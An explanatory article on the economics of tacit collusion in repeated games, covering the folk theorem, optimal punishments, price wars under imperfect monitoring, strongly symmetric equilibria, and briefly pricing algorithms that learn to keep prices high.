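# Tacit Collusion in Repeated Games: Symmetric Equilibria, Asymmetric Equilibria and the Behaviour of Learning Algorithms

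## Repeated competition and what counts as tacit collusion

Tacit collusion occurs when competing firms or bidders, without any agreement, keep prices more favourable to themselves than competition would allow. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes it as the ability of oligopolists (the few sellers in a concentrated market) to coordinate on higher prices or profits even without an explicit agreement. Economists study it with the theory of repeated games because the usual explanation depends on the same competitors meeting again.

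Two petrol stations on the same corner buy fuel at the same wholesale price. Either can win most of the other's customers by charging slightly less, and if they competed only once, this would push both prices down to cost. Yet neighbouring stations tend to make a profit, partly because each has to consider what the other will charge tomorrow in response.

### The stage game and its repetition

The stage game is the single round that the players repeat. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) uses a stage game in which two firms each choose a low or a high price. Each firm earns 2 if both choose low and 4 if both choose high. If they choose differently, the firm with the low price earns 6 and the other earns 1.

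A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by switching alone. Here, both firms set the low price in equilibrium, since a firm that switched to the high price would earn 1 instead of 2. Both would earn more if both set the high price, but that is not an equilibrium, because either firm could then raise its profit from 4 to 6 by undercutting the other. The Nash equilibrium of the stage game played once is called the static equilibrium, and playing it in every round is the competitive benchmark.

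A repeated game is the same stage game played many times by the same players, as when the two firms reset their prices every morning. In this example, repetition doesn't change the prices if both firms know which round is the last. In that round neither firm has future profits to protect, so both price low. Since nothing they do in the round before can change that, they price low in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The theory of tacit collusion therefore works mostly with games that have no known end.

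Discounting gives later payoffs less weight. A payoff in the next round counts γ times as much as the same payoff now, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A firm that earns 4 in every round values the stream at 4/(1−γ), which is 40 when γ is 0.9.

A strategy in a repeated game assigns an action to every possible history of play. One strategy is to price high until someone undercuts, and low forever after. If both firms follow it, they always charge high prices, and with these payoffs neither gains by undercutting as long as γ is at least 1/2.

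Harrington also describes a milder plan, in which one round of low prices follows an undercut and then high prices return. He presents it as a best reply for a firm that gives enough weight to future profits, but with the payoffs above, the punishment, though certain, is slightly too small to deter undercutting. Undercutting gains 2 immediately and costs 2 one round later, and the later 2 is worth less for any γ below 1.

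The threat of punishment also has to be credible. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player gains by deviating after any history, including those in which a player has already deviated. A threat to charge low prices for ever is credible because a low price is the best reply to a low price, but a threat to sell at a loss for ever is not, since a firm that had to carry it out would do better to stop.

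Monitoring is what the players observe about past actions. Sellers who post their prices online have perfect monitoring because they can see each other's prices. Bidders who learn only who won each auction have imperfect public monitoring, and have to infer from the winner's identity whether someone deviated from the collusive strategy.

### Agreement, parallel pricing and mistakes

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) uses the OECD's definitions. In explicit collusion, firms interact directly and agree on a price or output, whereas in tacit collusion each firm independently chooses its own most profitable strategy, aware that its results and its rivals' depend on each other. Software can be used in either kind. The Topkins case, cited in *Learning to Charge More* (2025), was explicit collusion, because poster sellers on Amazon's marketplace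 agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement.

The law also depends on whether firms have made an agreement. In Harrington's account of the US position, communication leads to collusion and collusion leads to high prices, but only the way firms arrive at collusion can be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements to limit competition, and courts have almost always required evidence of an overt act of communication before finding one. Firms that arrive at high prices merely by recognising their shared interest break no law. Judge Stephen Breyer thought this undesirable but hard to avoid, since a court can hardly order a firm to set its prices without considering how its competitors will react.

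Parallel pricing can occur with or without collusion. When the price of crude oil rises, every petrol station raises its price by about the same amount at about the same time, without colluding. The same pattern appears when one station raises its price to invite its neighbour to do the same, and the neighbour follows because it expects the first station to reverse the increase otherwise. Harrington doubts that economists can usually tell these cases apart with the confidence a court needs. The cases differ in what each station would have done if the other had behaved differently, and price records seldom include this information.

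Prices can also be high by mistake. Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's competition commissioner, gave an example in a 2017 speech. One bookseller's software matched a rival's price for a textbook, while the rival's software always charged 27% more than the first seller. Both prices rose to about 23 million dollars before anyone noticed. A less visible error arises in programs that ignore competitors when estimating demand, and so underestimate how sensitive customers are to price. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) mention this as "collusion by mistake" in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. A seller with such a program could earn more by cutting its price, and no threat of retaliation from rivals is stopping it.

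### Whether high prices are enough

Economists disagree about how much of this the word collusion should cover. Harrington says firms collude when their strategies contain a reward-punishment scheme, which rewards a firm for keeping to a supracompetitive price (one above the competitive level) and punishes it for departing from that price. He points out that firms could also get high prices by lobbying the government for a price floor, which nobody would call collusion. In his account, collusion is a self-enforcing contract, with no court behind it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) splits the requirement into two parts that researchers can check separately. First, the players' strategies must respond to departures from a prescribed path in a way that makes departing unprofitable. Second, carrying out that response must itself be optimal for the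 punisher, given the scheme.

Calvano and colleagues agree with Harrington, writing that for economists collusion is "not simply a synonym of high prices". Their reason is partly practical. A firm would soon drop software that was very bad at optimising, so the high prices it set would hardly be a matter for antitrust. They also point to a 2008 experiment by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, in which learning programs chose how much to produce. The programs restricted output, and so raised prices, even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. No threat can work under those conditions, which suggests that the programs had failed to learn the best strategy.

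By contrast, Abada and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers whatever rule or learning process produces them. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, compare this argument with Harrington's definition and adopt the definition Abada and colleagues favour, which counts as algorithmic collusion any persistent supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. *Learning to Charge More* likewise uses the term "naive collusion" for a profile of play that sustains a high price without punishment, and warns that a regulator's test for punishment would miss it. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) reports a similar finding but keeps the stricter vocabulary. In its model, two short-sighted firms independently revise their pricing algorithms and repeatedly arrive at collusive prices,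 even though every channel for explicit or implicit collusion is closed.

Researchers also disagree about how many players must take part for an outcome to count as collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes two sellers, one of whom draws prices from a fixed distribution while the other uses a program that learns the best reply to it. Neither threatens the other, yet both earn a constant fraction of the monopoly revenue, whereas they would earn almost nothing in the static equilibrium. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, agrees that this outcome is non-competitive, his term for any equilibrium of the repeated game that is not an equilibrium of the stage game, but denies that it is collusion. He argues that collusion needs at least two complicit parties, and that the second seller only did what any good pricing program does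 when it faces steady demand.

The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it affects how actual cases are judged. Two programs without memory that settle on high prices are colluding under the definition Abada and colleagues use, but not under Harrington's. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, call that case "spurious" and distinguish it both from misestimated demand and from programs that have learned to reward and punish. Both sides measure high prices relative to the static equilibrium, so the first step in any market is to calculate that equilibrium.

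### An auction with two bidders

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) study a market small enough to solve by hand. Their motivation is online advertising, where the same bidders may meet in thousands of auctions a day. In every round, two bidders compete for one indivisible object that each values at 1. They choose bids from an evenly spaced grid, b_i = i/(m+1) for i from 1 to m. With m = 19, the possible bids are 0.05, 0.10, ..., 0.95. The higher bid wins, a random draw settles ties, and the loser earns nothing. The winner pays its own bid in the first-price auction and the loser's bid in the second-price auction.

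Unequal bids cannot be an equilibrium in either format. The loser earns 0, but by matching the winner's bid b it would win half the time and expect (1−b)/2, which is at least 0.025. So suppose both bid b. Each expects (1−b)/2 under either rule, because both rules charge the same price when the bids are equal. A lower bid would earn 0, so only higher bids need checking.

If both bidders bid b in the second-price auction, one who bids higher wins for certain and still pays b, so that bidder's payoff doubles to 1−b. A bidder can gain this way from every tied bid except 0.95, the highest bid on the grid, so the only static equilibrium is for both to bid 0.95. Bidding 0.95 is also weakly dominant, meaning it never does worse than another bid, whatever the opponent does.

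In the first-price auction, a bidder who outbids the other pays the higher bid. If both bid b, raising the bid by one step yields 1−b−0.05, while staying yields (1−b)/2. Raising is better only if half the surplus, (1−b)/2, is more than 0.05, which requires b to be below 0.90. At 0.95 each, no higher bid exists and a lower one loses, so both bidders strictly prefer to stay. At 0.90 each, staying yields 0.10/2 = 0.05 and outbidding yields 1−0.95 = 0.05, so 0.90 each is an equilibrium, but a weak one.

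| Both bid | Each expects | Best payoff from outbidding, first-price | Best payoff from outbidding, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | no higher bid | no higher bid |

Banchio and Skrzypacz list the same equilibria, as does *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023), though they describe the equilibrium incentives as strict, which is incorrect for 0.90. At that bid, a bidder earns the same by matching the rival as by outbidding them. This holds for the second-highest bid on any such grid, not just when m = 19, because that bid leaves a surplus of two steps. Bidders who match each get half of it, or one step, and a bidder who outbids the rival also keeps one step.

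They keep the grid below 1 on purpose. If the bidders could bid 1, they would earn nothing in the static equilibrium and would lose nothing by bidding less. The second-price auction would also have more equilibria. For instance, one bidder could bid 1 and the other 0.05, because the loser could at best tie at a price of 1, which leaves no surplus. With this grid, each bidder expects to earn 0.025 a round under competition. If both bid 0.05, each expects 0.475, nineteen times as much.

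### From bids to prices

The first-price auction is equivalent to price competition, with low bids corresponding to high prices. Suppose that two sellers with no costs offer the same good to one buyer, who will pay up to 1 and takes the cheaper offer, choosing at random if the prices are equal. A price p corresponds to a bid b = 1−p. The seller who makes the sale earns p, just as the winning bidder earns 1−b, and undercutting by 0.05 has the same effect on profit as outbidding by 0.05. In the static equilibria, both sellers charge 0.05 or, in a weak equilibrium, 0.10. The collusive pair of bids at 0.05 becomes a pair of prices at 0.95, nearly the most the buyer would pay. The auctioneer loses from collusion in the auction, as the buyer does in the market.

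Economists call this kind of price-setting Bertrand competition, after Joseph Bertrand, who analysed it in 1883. The second-price auction also has a counterpart, in which the seller with the lower price makes the sale but receives the other seller's price. A buyer who invites tenders could use this rule, but ordinary shops do not.

The match is exact only if the buyer takes the same quantity at any price up to 1. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, by Bichler and colleagues, gives a version in which the seller with the lowest price serves the whole market and tied sellers share it, but total demand is proportional to 1−p. If sellers have no costs, their joint profit is then proportional to p(1−p), which is largest at a price of 0.50, so colluding sellers would have no reason to raise the price to 0.95. The match is weaker still when products differ, because some customers stay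 with the more expensive seller. Calvano and colleagues simulate a market of this kind with a unit cost of 1. Its static equilibrium price is about 1.473 and its monopoly price about 1.925, according to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who rebuilt it. Competing sellers in this market therefore earn a margin of nearly half their cost, and only prices above 1.473 count as supracompetitive.

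## How repetition sustains collusive prices: the folk theorem

A firm that undercuts a collusive price earns more today and, if its rivals retaliate, less afterwards. Collusion can last when the later loss, discounted to the present, is at least as large as the immediate gain. The rest of the theory concerns how large a loss rivals can credibly threaten.

### The gain from undercutting and the loss that follows

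Suppose a firm earns C in every round of collusion, D in the round in which it deviates, and P in every round after that. Colluding is worth C/(1−γ) and deviating is worth D + γP/(1−γ), so the firm has no reason to deviate if

C/(1−γ) ≥ D + γP/(1−γ), or equivalently γ ≥ (D−C)/(D−P).

The fraction on the right is the critical discount factor, the lowest γ at which the arrangement is an equilibrium. It falls when deviating is less tempting and when the punishment is harsher.

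Harrington's game of low and high prices is a prisoner's dilemma with C = 4, D = 6 and P = 2, so the formula gives (6−4)/(6−2) = 1/2, the threshold mentioned earlier. Game theorists call the strategy behind this calculation a grim trigger, because one deviation sets off a punishment that never ends. Shorter punishments can work if the firms are more patient. One round of low prices is never enough here, but with two rounds the deviator loses 2γ + 2γ², which matches its gain of 2 from deviating once γ reaches about 0.62.

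Ivaldi and colleagues apply the same condition to n identical sellers of one product, where the cheapest seller serves the whole market and tied sellers share it. Let π be the total profit at the collusive price. Each firm earns π/n by colluding, almost π by undercutting slightly, and nothing once all prices have fallen to cost. Substituting these values gives γ ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is 1/2 for two firms, 2/3 for three and 0.9 for ten. An extra competitor makes collusion harder because each firm has more customers to steal and a smaller share of the collusive profit to lose. If shares are unequal, the smallest firm is the most tempted to undercut. With a 60–40 split between two firms, the firm with 40% will collude only if γ is at least 0.6.

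The condition doesn't depend on the profit π, so neither the size of the market nor the price, up to the monopoly level, matters. If firms are patient enough to sustain any price above cost, they can sustain the monopoly price. Ivaldi and colleagues note that this all-or-nothing result is special to the example. In other markets, the highest sustainable price can rise gradually with γ.

In practice, γ depends on how long rivals take to notice and respond. In an MIT lecture, Ellison (2022) gives the example of two manufacturers competing for a fighter-jet contract that comes up every 15 years. A firm that cheats on one contract faces no retaliation until the next, so γ is very small. For ordinary products, he worries that the formula makes collusion look too easy. A discount factor of 0.99 is reasonable for a month or less, and at 0.99 a hundred firms could sustain the monopoly price even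 if each took a month to notice a rival's price cut. He doubts this typically happens, and thinks the most important reason is that firms often can't tell whether a rival has cheated.

### Which payoffs repetition can support

The folk theorem generalises these examples to any stage game with finitely many actions. It concerns average payoffs, which are discounted sums multiplied by 1−γ, so that a firm earning 4 in every round has an average of 4. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, use two definitions to state it:

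- A list of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if some combination of actions produces it, or if it is a weighted average of lists that combinations of actions produce. Players can achieve a weighted average by acting on a random draw that they all see, or approximately by alternating between outcomes.
- A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player, given that the player responds optimally. The others may randomise.

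No equilibrium can give a player an average payoff below the minmax payoff, because the player could always get at least that much by choosing a best reply in each round. In Harrington's game the minmax payoff is 2, because a firm whose rival charges the low price can earn either 2 or 1.

According to the original folk theorem, if players are patient enough, every feasible list of payoffs that gives each player more than their minmax payoff is the average outcome of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. It is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. In the proof, everyone plays the actions that produce the desired payoffs, and if someone deviates, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff forever. But this threat may not be credible, because minmaxing a rival can reduce the punishers' own payoffs so much that they would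 rather ignore the deviation.

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used the static equilibrium as the threat instead. Suppose a feasible list of payoffs gives every player strictly more than some equilibrium of the stage game. Then, for all γ close enough to 1, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the players' average payoffs are those in the list. The threat is credible because each player's action in the static equilibrium is a best reply to the others' actions. Friedman claimed only a Nash equilibrium, but Fudenberg and Maskin point out that his strategies are also subgame-perfect.

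This theorem doesn't cover every outcome that repetition can sustain. Suppose two firms with no costs choose quantities, and the price is 1 minus their total output. In the static equilibrium, called the Cournot equilibrium, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If one firm instead produces 1/2 and the other 1/4, they earn 1/8 and 1/16. The smaller firm would earn more in the static equilibrium, so the threat of returning to it wouldn't deter that firm from deviating. But the smaller firm's minmax payoff is 0, because the larger firm could produce 1 and drive the price to zero. Fudenberg and Maskin mention this kind of outcome, known as a Stackelberg outcome, as one that Friedman's theorem can't establish.

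The folk theorem states that with two players, for every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than the minmax payoff, some subgame-perfect equilibrium produces that pair when the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. With three or more players, the same holds if the set of such payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players.

### Rewarding the punishers

This is hard to prove because punishing can hurt the punisher more than the offender. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which the punisher receives −2 a round while the offender receives 0. The punisher will accept this only under threat of a longer punishment for refusing, and whoever carries out that punishment must be threatened with an even longer one. If players don't discount the future, punishments can grow indefinitely. With discounting, the present value of the loss from even an endless punishment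 is finite, so the chain of threats eventually fails.

With two players, the solution is for each to minmax the other for a fixed number of rounds after a deviation and then return to collusion. If either deviates during the punishment, the punishment restarts. A player who refuses to punish only postpones the return to collusion, so the same threat enforces both the collusion and the punishment.

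Three players may be unable to minmax each other at the same time, and in some games the theorem is false. Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample has three players who each choose one of two actions. All three earn 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so every minmax payoff is 0. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4.

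To see why, let a be the lowest average that any equilibrium approaches. In any round, at least two of the three players must each choose the same action with probability 1/2 or more. The third player can choose that action too and earn at least 1/4 in that round. From the next round on, that player averages at least a, since no equilibrium gives less. Every equilibrium must therefore give at least (1−γ)/4 + γa. Some equilibria give almost exactly a, so a ≥ (1−γ)/4 + γa, which means a is at least 1/4.

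The three players always earn the same, so none can punish another without suffering equally. The dimension condition excludes such games. It ensures that some outcomes raise one player's payoff slightly while leaving the others' unchanged. Games between competing sellers usually satisfy it, because any one seller could serve the whole market while the rest earned nothing.

Fudenberg and Maskin's proof uses this freedom to reward the punishers. Measure payoffs so that everyone's minmax payoff is 0, and choose a fallback outcome that gives each player less than the target but more than 0. Play then goes through up to three phases:

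1. Everyone plays the actions that produce the target payoffs until some player j deviates.
2. The others minmax j for a fixed number of rounds, N.
3. Play moves permanently to an outcome in which j gets the fallback payoff and everyone else gets the fallback payoff plus a small bonus, ε.

If any player k deviates in phase 2 or 3, phase 2 begins again with k as the punished player. A player who deviates from the target actions gets at most one very good round, then earns nothing for N rounds and the fallback payoff afterwards, so a long enough N makes deviating unprofitable. The punished player can earn at most 0 by resisting, and resisting delays the fallback payoff. A punisher who refuses to punish may avoid a large loss but gives up ε in every later round. Those lost payoffs are worth about ε/(1−γ) in total, which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so a sufficiently patient punisher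 keeps punishing.

The dimension condition is stronger than necessary. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, require only that no two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning that no player's payoffs can be obtained from another's by a shift and a positive rescaling. Three players who divide a fixed sum fail the dimension condition, since any two shares determine the third, but they can meet the weaker condition because their interests differ. Abreu and colleagues also prove that the weaker condition is necessary in a wide class of games, and correct a small error in the 1986 proof, which overlooked targets on the lower boundary of the feasible set.

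### Penal codes and the harshest credible threat

The folk theorem describes what happens as γ approaches 1. In *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, Abreu (1988) studied what players can sustain at a given γ in equilibria without randomisation.

His framework is easiest to use with the one-shot deviation principle. Under this principle, a set of strategies is subgame-perfect if no player, after any history, gains by deviating for one round and then returning to the prescribed strategy. The principle holds because discounting makes the distant future negligible, so a profitable plan with infinitely many deviations would still be profitable if cut off after enough rounds. The last deviation in the shortened plan is either profitable by itself or can be dropped without loss. Dropping deviations this way, starting from the last, eventually leaves one that is profitable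 by itself.

Abreu describes a strategy profile as a set of paths, each listing what every player does from then on. A simple profile for n players needs only n+1 paths, the one they intend to follow and a punishment path for each player. Whenever player j deviates, from the intended path or from any punishment, everyone moves to the start of j's punishment path. Abreu proves that each player has a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium, and he calls the set of these an optimal penal code. Any equilibrium path can also be produced by a simple profile that threatens each player with that player's own worst equilibrium. In his words, there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime", since the same punishment can follow both large and small deviations.

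The quantity market shows how much a better penal code can achieve. If both firms produce 1/4, each earns 1/8, half the monopoly profit. A firm's best deviation is to produce 3/8, which raises its profit by 1/64 to 9/64. If the firms punish deviation by reverting permanently to the Cournot equilibrium, the critical discount factor is 9/17, or about 0.53.

Instead of reverting permanently, the firms can punish a deviation with a single round in which both produce 5/12, then return to 1/4 each. In the punishment round each earns 5/72 instead of 1/8, a loss of 1/18. A firm that deviates from collusion gains 1/64 but loses γ/18 in discounted profit one round later, so deviating doesn't pay if γ is at least 9/32, or about 0.28. The firms must also be willing to carry out the punishment. A firm that cut its output during the punishment round would gain at most 1/64, but the punishment would then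 be repeated, and the firm would lose another γ/18. The condition on γ is the same, so a single round of punishment lets far less patient firms collude than permanent reversion does.

No such improvement is possible in the auction with bids from 0.05 to 0.95. A bidder who always bids 0.95 either ties or wins outright. A tie pays 0.025 on average, and an outright win pays at least 0.05 in either format, so the bidder can secure 0.025 whatever the opponent does. The opponent can hold the bidder to that amount by also bidding 0.95. The minmax payoff is therefore 0.025, which is also what each bidder earns in the static equilibrium at 0.95.

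Banchio and Skrzypacz use permanent reversion to this equilibrium as the punishment to work out which collusive arrangements the bidders can sustain. No equilibrium can give a bidder a lower payoff, so a more elaborate penal code could not reduce any critical discount factor in either auction. A threat to revert to the other first-price equilibrium, at 0.90, would be weaker because it leaves each bidder a payoff of 0.05 a round. Grim triggers are also the harshest threat in Harrington's game and in the market with n identical sellers, because static competition again holds every firm to its minmax payoff.

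### Price wars in which nobody has cheated

With perfect monitoring, firms never have to carry out a well-designed threat. Each firm sees that deviating would be a mistake, so none deviates and an observer sees only steady high prices. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, argue that this result follows from assuming certainty.

In their model, firms choose how much to produce and see the market price, but not each other's output. The price also depends on random demand, so a low price can result from either weak demand or a rival producing too much. The firms restrict output as long as the price stays above a trigger level. If it falls below that level, they produce Cournot quantities for T−1 rounds, whatever happens to the price in that time, and then restrict output again.

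Let π_C be a firm's expected profit in a collusive round, π_N its profit in a Cournot round, and F the probability that the price in a collusive round falls below the trigger. The value of the arrangement to the firm is

π_N/(1−γ) + (π_C − π_N)/(1 − γ + (γ − γ^T)F).

The formula gives the value of permanent competition plus the value of the extra profit from collusion, which falls as price wars become more frequent. A firm that produces more than its share raises its own π_C but also raises F. In equilibrium, these two effects cancel for a small increase in output, so no firm overproduces, but price wars still happen because demand is sometimes weak.

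When the price collapses, each firm can work out that its rivals kept to their quotas and that weak demand caused the fall. The firms start a price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and everyone would do it. As in Friedman's theorem, the threat is credible because the firms play a static equilibrium for the length of the price war.

Ellison teaches a simpler version, taken from Jean Tirole's textbook, in which the trade-off is easy to calculate. Two firms set prices for one large customer, who in any month orders nothing with probability α. A firm that makes no sale can't tell whether the customer stayed away or its rival secretly undercut it. If either firm sells nothing, both price at cost for L months and then return to the monopoly price. This is an equilibrium if

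2(1−α)γ − (1−2α)γ^(L+1) ≥ 1.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the left side is 0.97 for a one-month price war and 1.04 for a two-month one, so a price war must last at least two months to deter cheating. The firms then earn, on average, about 85% of what they would earn by always charging the monopoly price. Permanent reversion would also deter cheating, but the first month without an order would end collusion for good, and the average would fall to about 53%. When price wars occur in equilibrium, longer ones reduce the firms' average profits, so the firms do best with the shortest price war that still deters cheating.

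Green and Porter's model changed how economists interpret unstable prices. Many had taken recurrent price wars as evidence that an industry's cartels kept collapsing and that regulators therefore had little to do there. In the model, price wars sustain collusion. Green and Porter thought the American rail freight industry of the 1880s fitted their assumptions well. Porter's estimates for that industry correspond to roughly one price war a year, lasting about ten weeks. Ellison considers it an open question whether weak demand or actual cheating set off those wars. The question is hard to settle because the model depends on nobody being able to observe the difference.

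### What the theorem leaves open

Playing the static equilibrium in every round is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game at every γ, so patience adds collusive equilibria without removing the competitive one. In the auction example, sufficiently patient bidders have an equilibrium for every average revenue from 0.05 to 0.95 a round, the lowest and highest revenues that the grid of bids allows. An economist who knows only that the bidders are patient therefore can't rule out any average revenue in this range, in either auction format.

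Setting an end date doesn't necessarily narrow the range of equilibrium outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in a long but finite game between two players, a small probability that a player is "crazy", with unusual payoffs, can sustain approximately any outcome the folk theorem allows. The outcome depends on the kind of craziness the modeller assumes.

Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not predict which equilibrium will emerge. They nevertheless use the critical discount factor to measure how easy collusion is, and treat anything that lowers it as facilitating collusion. The critical discount factor is a reasonable measure of where collusion is possible, but concluding that collusion is more likely there requires a further assumption. If two markets both have critical discount factors far below the firms' actual γ, an economist cannot tell from the difference between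 those factors which market will have high prices.

Ellison notes that economists who need a definite prediction often restrict the strategies they allow. They may assume static equilibrium or look for a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which players respond only to what affects current or future payoffs, such as costs and capacity. Past prices don't affect today's payoffs in a plain repeated pricing game, so the Markov restriction rules out grim triggers by assumption. Neither approach explains why real firms would ignore their rivals' past prices.

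The theorem also assumes that each player correctly expects the strategies the others will follow, including how they would respond to deviations that never happen. It doesn't explain how two firms that start out competing would come to share those expectations. Green and Porter recognized this gap in their own model. They allowed that firms might settle on a trigger price and a length of price war spontaneously, but they thought it more natural to assume an explicit agreement because this requires so much coordination.

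## When all players must act alike: strongly symmetric equilibria

Economists often narrow the folk theorem's range of outcomes in games between identical players by considering only equilibria in which everyone acts alike. *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games* (2023) defines a strongly symmetric equilibrium as one in which, after any history, all players choose the same action or the same random mixture of actions. The game must also be symmetric, meaning that all players have the same options and swapping two players' actions swaps their payoffs.

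The definition requires players to act alike after every history, including those in which one of them has just cheated. Grim trigger is strongly symmetric in Harrington's game of low and high prices because, after one player undercuts the other, both set the low price.

Equal payoffs don't make an equilibrium strongly symmetric. If two bidders toss a coin to decide who wins the first auction and then take turns winning, they expect the same profit, but in every auction one bids to win and the other bids to lose.

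Players can also follow identical strategies and still fail the test. Under tit-for-tat, each firm starts with the high price and then copies whatever its rival charged in the previous round. If firm 1 undercuts once, firm 2 prices low in the next round while firm 1, copying firm 2's earlier high price, goes back up. The two then alternate out of step for as long as they keep to the rule. (In Harrington's game, tit-for-tat isn't subgame-perfect at any discount factor either. Deterring the first undercut requires γ to be at least 2/3, but once both firms have priced low, either would gain by raising its price if γ is above 1/4.)

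Some equilibria are symmetric only while nobody deviates. Under Fudenberg and Maskin's scheme for rewarding punishers, every firm can charge the same price for years, but after a deviation the offender and the punishers take different roles. Identical prices therefore don't prove that an equilibrium is strongly symmetric.

### One number for everyone's future

Players who act alike after every history also have the same expected payoff after every history, so a single number gives that payoff for all of them. Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, notes that if the players can all see a random draw, the payoffs they can reach in strongly symmetric equilibria form an interval. The highest and lowest of these payoffs therefore determine the whole set.

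In *Extremal equilibria of oligopolistic supergames* (1986), Abreu used this simplification to find the harshest symmetric punishments for firms that choose quantities. For one round, the stick, all firms produce so much that they earn little or even lose money. Then comes the carrot, when they return to the most profitable collusive output they can sustain. If any firm doesn't take part in the stick, they all repeat it. A long, mild punishment could cost the firms just as much in total, but the short, harsh one is easier to enforce because a firm can't earn much by producing less while its rivals produce so much.

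Let π(x) be each firm's profit when all produce x, and let d(x) be the extra profit a firm could make in one round by deviating alone. A collusive output c and a stick output s form an equilibrium if

d(c) ≤ γ[π(c) − π(s)] and d(s) ≤ γ[π(c) − π(s)].

The right-hand sides are the same because a deviation in either phase leads the firms to produce s instead of c in the next round.

In the earlier quantity market with two firms, d(x) is (1−3x)²/4. The single punishment round at 5/12 was a stick of this kind, and it sustained the monopoly output for any γ of at least 9/32. Less patient firms can still collude partially. They do best when both conditions hold with equality, which gives c = 1/3 − 8γ/27 and s = 1/3 + 8γ/27. When γ is 0.2, each firm normally produces about 0.274 and threatens to produce 0.393. This earns the firms about 92% of the extra profit that monopoly output would bring over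 Cournot competition. With permanent Cournot competition as the threat, they could get only about 60% of it.

*A note on Abreu (1986)* (2010) quotes Abreu as saying that solving for the best two-phase punishment also determines the most collusion that symmetric punishments can sustain. He also acknowledges that optimal asymmetric punishments have "a rather complicated structure", and that he could not describe them as completely as the symmetric ones. Theorists therefore favour symmetric equilibria partly because they can solve for them, and this is not evidence that firms behave this way.

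Shared punishment also hurts every player, so they would all gain by agreeing to call it off. Subgame perfection doesn't rule this out, because it considers only deviations by individuals. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) examines equilibria that must also survive joint deviations by groups. In one of its examples, grim trigger is subgame-perfect whenever γ is at least 1/3, yet no strongly symmetric plan survives joint deviations at any γ. This is a serious objection to shared punishment in a cartel whose members talk to each other, but it matters less for tacit collusion, where the firms have no obvious way to arrange a joint return to high prices.

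### Punishing everyone for a noisy signal

Shared punishments reduce everyone's payoffs when signals are noisy, because the players must sometimes carry them out even when nobody has cheated, as in Green and Porter's price wars.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, looked for the best symmetric equilibrium in Green and Porter's model, where prices are noisy. They found an optimal equilibrium with only two output levels. Firms produce the first until the price falls outside one set of values, then produce the second until the price falls outside another set, when they return to the first. After every round, play continues with either the best or the worst symmetric equilibrium.

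*Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010) quotes Pearce's explanation of why the best scheme has no intermediate punishments. To deter cheating, a milder punishment would have to follow a wider range of prices, which would separate good behaviour from bad less well. The firms do better to punish only after the most suspicious prices, and then as harshly as they can.

Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed how much value these punishments must destroy. Suppose that cooperation pays each player u a round and that a player who deviates alone gains g. A bad signal appears with probability b if everyone cooperates and with probability lb if one player deviates, so l is the signal's likelihood ratio. After a bad signal, everyone's average future payoff falls by an expected amount L. Deviating raises the chance of that loss by (l−1)b, so deterrence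 requires

γ(l−1)bL ≥ (1−γ)g.

Players who all cooperate still see the bad signal with probability b, which costs each of them γbL on average. By the condition above, this cost is at least (1−γ)g/(l−1). The best average payoff v consists of (1−γ)u from the current round and γ(v − bL) from the future, and therefore

v ≤ u − g/(l−1).

The discount factor cancels out of this bound, so patience helps the players reach it but can't raise it. The folk theorem therefore fails for strongly symmetric equilibria under noisy monitoring. If there are several possible signals, l is the likelihood ratio of the one that most strongly indicates a deviation.

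Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, gives the example of a partnership in which two players each choose to work or shirk. Each earns 2 if both work and 0 if both shirk. If only one shirks, the shirker earns 3 and the other earns −1. Suppose the bad signal appears 10% of the time when both work and 40% of the time when one shirks. The gain from shirking while the other works, g, is then 1, and the bad signal is l = 4 times as likely when one player shirks. The best payoff in a strongly symmetric equilibrium is therefore 2 − g/(l − 1) = 2 − 1/3, or about 1.67.

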